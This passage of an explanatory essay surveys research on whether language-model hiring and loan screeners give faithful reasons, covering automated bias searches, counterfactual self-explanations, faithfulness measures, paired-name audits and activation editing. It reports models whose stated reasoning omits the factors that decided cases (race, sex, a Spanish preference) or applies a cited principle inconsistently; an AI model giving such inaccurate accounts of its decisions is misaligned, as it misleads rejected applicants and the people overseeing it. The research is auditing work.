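Karvonen and Marks tested race and sex because people already worried about them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other influences. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 examples of the task and proposes factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes it.
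3. The program runs the model under test on both versions and checks whether the acceptance rates differ by more than chance would explain.
4. It reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If no more than 30 percent of it cites the factor as a reason, the program reports an unstated influence.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 inputs from Karvonen and Marks's hiring data, using a software engineering job. Five of the models favored women without this appearing in their reasoning, and five favored applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also had a 4-point higher acceptance rate for applicants whose CVs emphasized Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Many other factors changed decisions, such as how close the applicant lived, but those appeared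 in the models' reasoning.

The same team tested loan decisions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected application and as acceptable in the approved one.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok's reasoning often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The program counts this as a mention and drops the factor, even if the factor affected the decision.

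To check the program, the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 test cases. The program detected 85 percent of these biases, but it can't find an influence that the first language model doesn't suggest.

### Can a model say what would have changed its decision?

A rejected applicant might ask the language model that screened them what would have got them an interview. The model will readily answer, and unlike most explanations, its answer is easy to test by making the suggested change to the application and running the model again.

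Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They used three tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease, each small enough to list every possible input. In the income task, the model guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that would alter each answer.

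| | When the prompt asked for any change that would alter the answer | When the prompt asked for the smallest such change |
|---|---|---|
| The change altered the answer (income task) | 97% | 36% |
| The change was the smallest possible (all tasks) | 3% | 15% |

The figures are averages over the seven models. If the prompt didn't ask for a small change, the models usually proposed a huge one. The changes OpenAI's o3 proposed always altered its answer, but in 46 percent of the cases where it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an extreme example doesn't show an applicant how small a change would have been enough. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, most models made one too small to have any effect, so an applicant who followed that advice would be rejected again.

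Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. In the model they checked, 91 percent of failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so its answers were stable. The best models could also almost always identify the smallest of several changes. But when the researchers read 30 samples of one model's reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own answer. The model treated the task as a question about some other system. Telling it to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent. The researchers point out that training rarely rewards a model for predicting its own behavior.

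All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and size seems to help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models by having them edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The success rate was about 12 points higher for each doubling of model size. When the models were asked to identify the key reasons before editing, their edits were smaller and closer to what people considered important, but changed the model's answer less often. A reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less truthful ones.

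*iFlip* (2026) gives a model repeated feedback on its attempts at an explanation, including its confidence in each answer, and gets better results than methods that make a single attempt. The explanation then comes from a search, much like the one that finds counterfactuals for an ordinary credit model, and no longer depends on how accurately the model can describe itself. An employer could do something similar by running the screener on a CV with the proposed changes before suggesting them to the applicant.

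### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

Results for newer models are more favorable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a truthful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, one of which was about whether employees would soon leave their jobs. A second language model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the explanation and once with the explanation.

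The researchers measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 86 percent with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behavior.

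A plausible explanation might help an observer wherever it came from. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 2 to 4 points, depending on the model family. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information about that model that an outsider lacks, but most of the benefit came from information that another good model could also supply.

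Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer. The newest models still produced such explanations, at rates of 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve despite that principle, again killing the men.

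These results are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks. A CV screener may decide most cases on experience and skills and describe this accurately in its reasons, so an observer who read them could predict most of its decisions. The reasons could still omit race in all 63 cases where the name decided the outcome, and this would barely lower the average. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst ones.

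Training can make models' reports more accurate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had models choose between options, estimated from the choices how much weight they gave each attribute, and asked them to state those weights. After GPT-4o was trained to answer such questions, the correlation between its stated and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71, including in situations it had not trained on. Even after this large improvement, the stated weights account for about half of the variation in the actual ones, so a rejected applicant could still receive the wrong principal reason. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can also learn to describe their internal workings.

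### Testing a screener from outside

Changing the input and checking whether the decision changes is a way to test a model without relying on its stated reasons. Rotterdam's critics tested the fraud model this way, and the method can also track changes from one generation of models to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and required one-word answers.

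GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, made different decisions for the two names in 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1 percent of all pairs. A field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in the same direction. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or sex.

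This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that names no longer matter. Each of the newer models gave the two candidates different answers because of their names in at least 547 pairs, even if these differences cancel out and the average is zero. Gao and colleagues also used a short instruction without a company description. Models passed this kind of test in Karvonen and Marks's experiment before the realistic details were added.

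Free text makes such tests harder than they were in Rotterdam, where the reporters could change a field from "woman" to "man". Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 CVs for men and women. After the researchers removed all direct references to gender, a program could still identify it from the wording 81 percent of the time. Swapping the name on a CV leaves these clues in place, so the test may miss part of the effect. In the same experiment, the average gender gap in screening was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

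Averages can also hide differences in real hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one supplier's algorithms, which were not language models. About 26 percent of applications from Black candidates went to positions where the algorithm put Black candidates at a disadvantage by the standards of American employment law. The researchers could see this only by examining each position separately. They also found that multiple employers rejected the same people more often than they would have if their decisions had been independent.

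Using a different supplier may not help these applicants, because language models from different companies also tend to reject the same people, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Liu & Wang on LLM Screeners* (2026). Wang, Liu and Wang ran seven screeners on 800 invented CVs and estimated each one's decision rule from measurable features of the text. Like other global surrogates, these estimated rules can include only features that somebody decided to measure.

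Few outsiders have the access they need to test hiring systems. Bommasani and colleagues say no other independent group has studied hiring algorithms in use at the scale they did. A lawsuit against Workday, which sells screening software, may force more disclosure. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Tests of general-purpose models, most of which favored Black and female candidates, are weak evidence about those claims because a product may use a different model or different instructions.

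### Editing the model's internal features

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence of race and sex inside four open models. They ran each model on short texts about people of different races and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model read a CV, they then changed its activations at every word and in every layer:

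v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

- v is the list of activations for one word in one layer, and v′ is the edited list.
- u is the direction for race, scaled to length 1.
- v · u measures how far the activations point in that direction.
- b is the midpoint between the values for the two groups.

Suppose the average value is 4 for texts about white people and 2 for texts about Black people, so b is 3. If Baker's CV has a value of 3.8 and Williams's has 2.1, the edit sets both to 3. It leaves everything at right angles to this direction unchanged, which should include most of what the model encodes about the two applicants' experience.

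The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all of them. Its side effects differed between models:

| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Candidates accepted in the realistic setting, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
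| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would increase the average by 6 points, and doing so for both race and sex would increase it by about 12. The actual increase was 13.5 points, so the edit probably changed something else too.

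Editing can reveal things that the other tests can't. In one experiment, researchers removed the candidates' names and added a line about a college alumni network. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An outside test can detect this preference, but not whether the models responded to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. An edit for race, derived from texts unrelated to these colleges, greatly reduced the gap. This is good evidence that the models had treated the college partly as a proxy for race.

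The method requires access to the model's activations, which employers don't get when they rent a commercial model over the internet. Somebody also has to think of race before collecting the texts that reveal its direction, so the method would miss an influence that nobody suspects. And removing the influence of race doesn't explain why the models favored Black candidates.

### What a rejected applicant learns from a fluent reason

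Baker would need no training to understand that his CV looked dated and his experience was mostly military, and he could ask follow-up questions. A written reason therefore takes less expertise to understand than a list of SHAP values or a table of points. But checking whether the reason is true takes as much expertise as before, because someone has to rerun the model on altered CVs and know how many decisions would change by chance.

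A written reason also reduces secrecy only if it is accurate. A bank that keeps its scorecard secret knows what is in it, but an employer that reads only its screening model's reasons may unknowingly pass on an explanation that omits the deciding factor. In the EU, companies must explain the procedure they "actually applied" to someone's data, so forwarding the model's account would be risky unless the employer had tested it.

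The model remains inscrutable. The reason it states resembles a local surrogate, except that no program has fitted it to the model's outputs or measured its fidelity. Even if such reasons had high average fidelity over thousands of other cases, Baker couldn't tell from that average whether his own explanation was misleading.

Stated reasons may do the most harm by hiding nonintuitive rules. Anyone who reads the imaginary lender's rule about suede shoes can ask the lender to defend it. A language model that had picked up the same pattern could refuse an applicant because of it but cite thin savings. QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers is a real example. A manager who saw that preference stated as a rule would ask what Spanish has to do with software engineering. But the model's reasoning mostly mentions skills and experience, which a manager would expect, so the manager would have no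 cause to ask.
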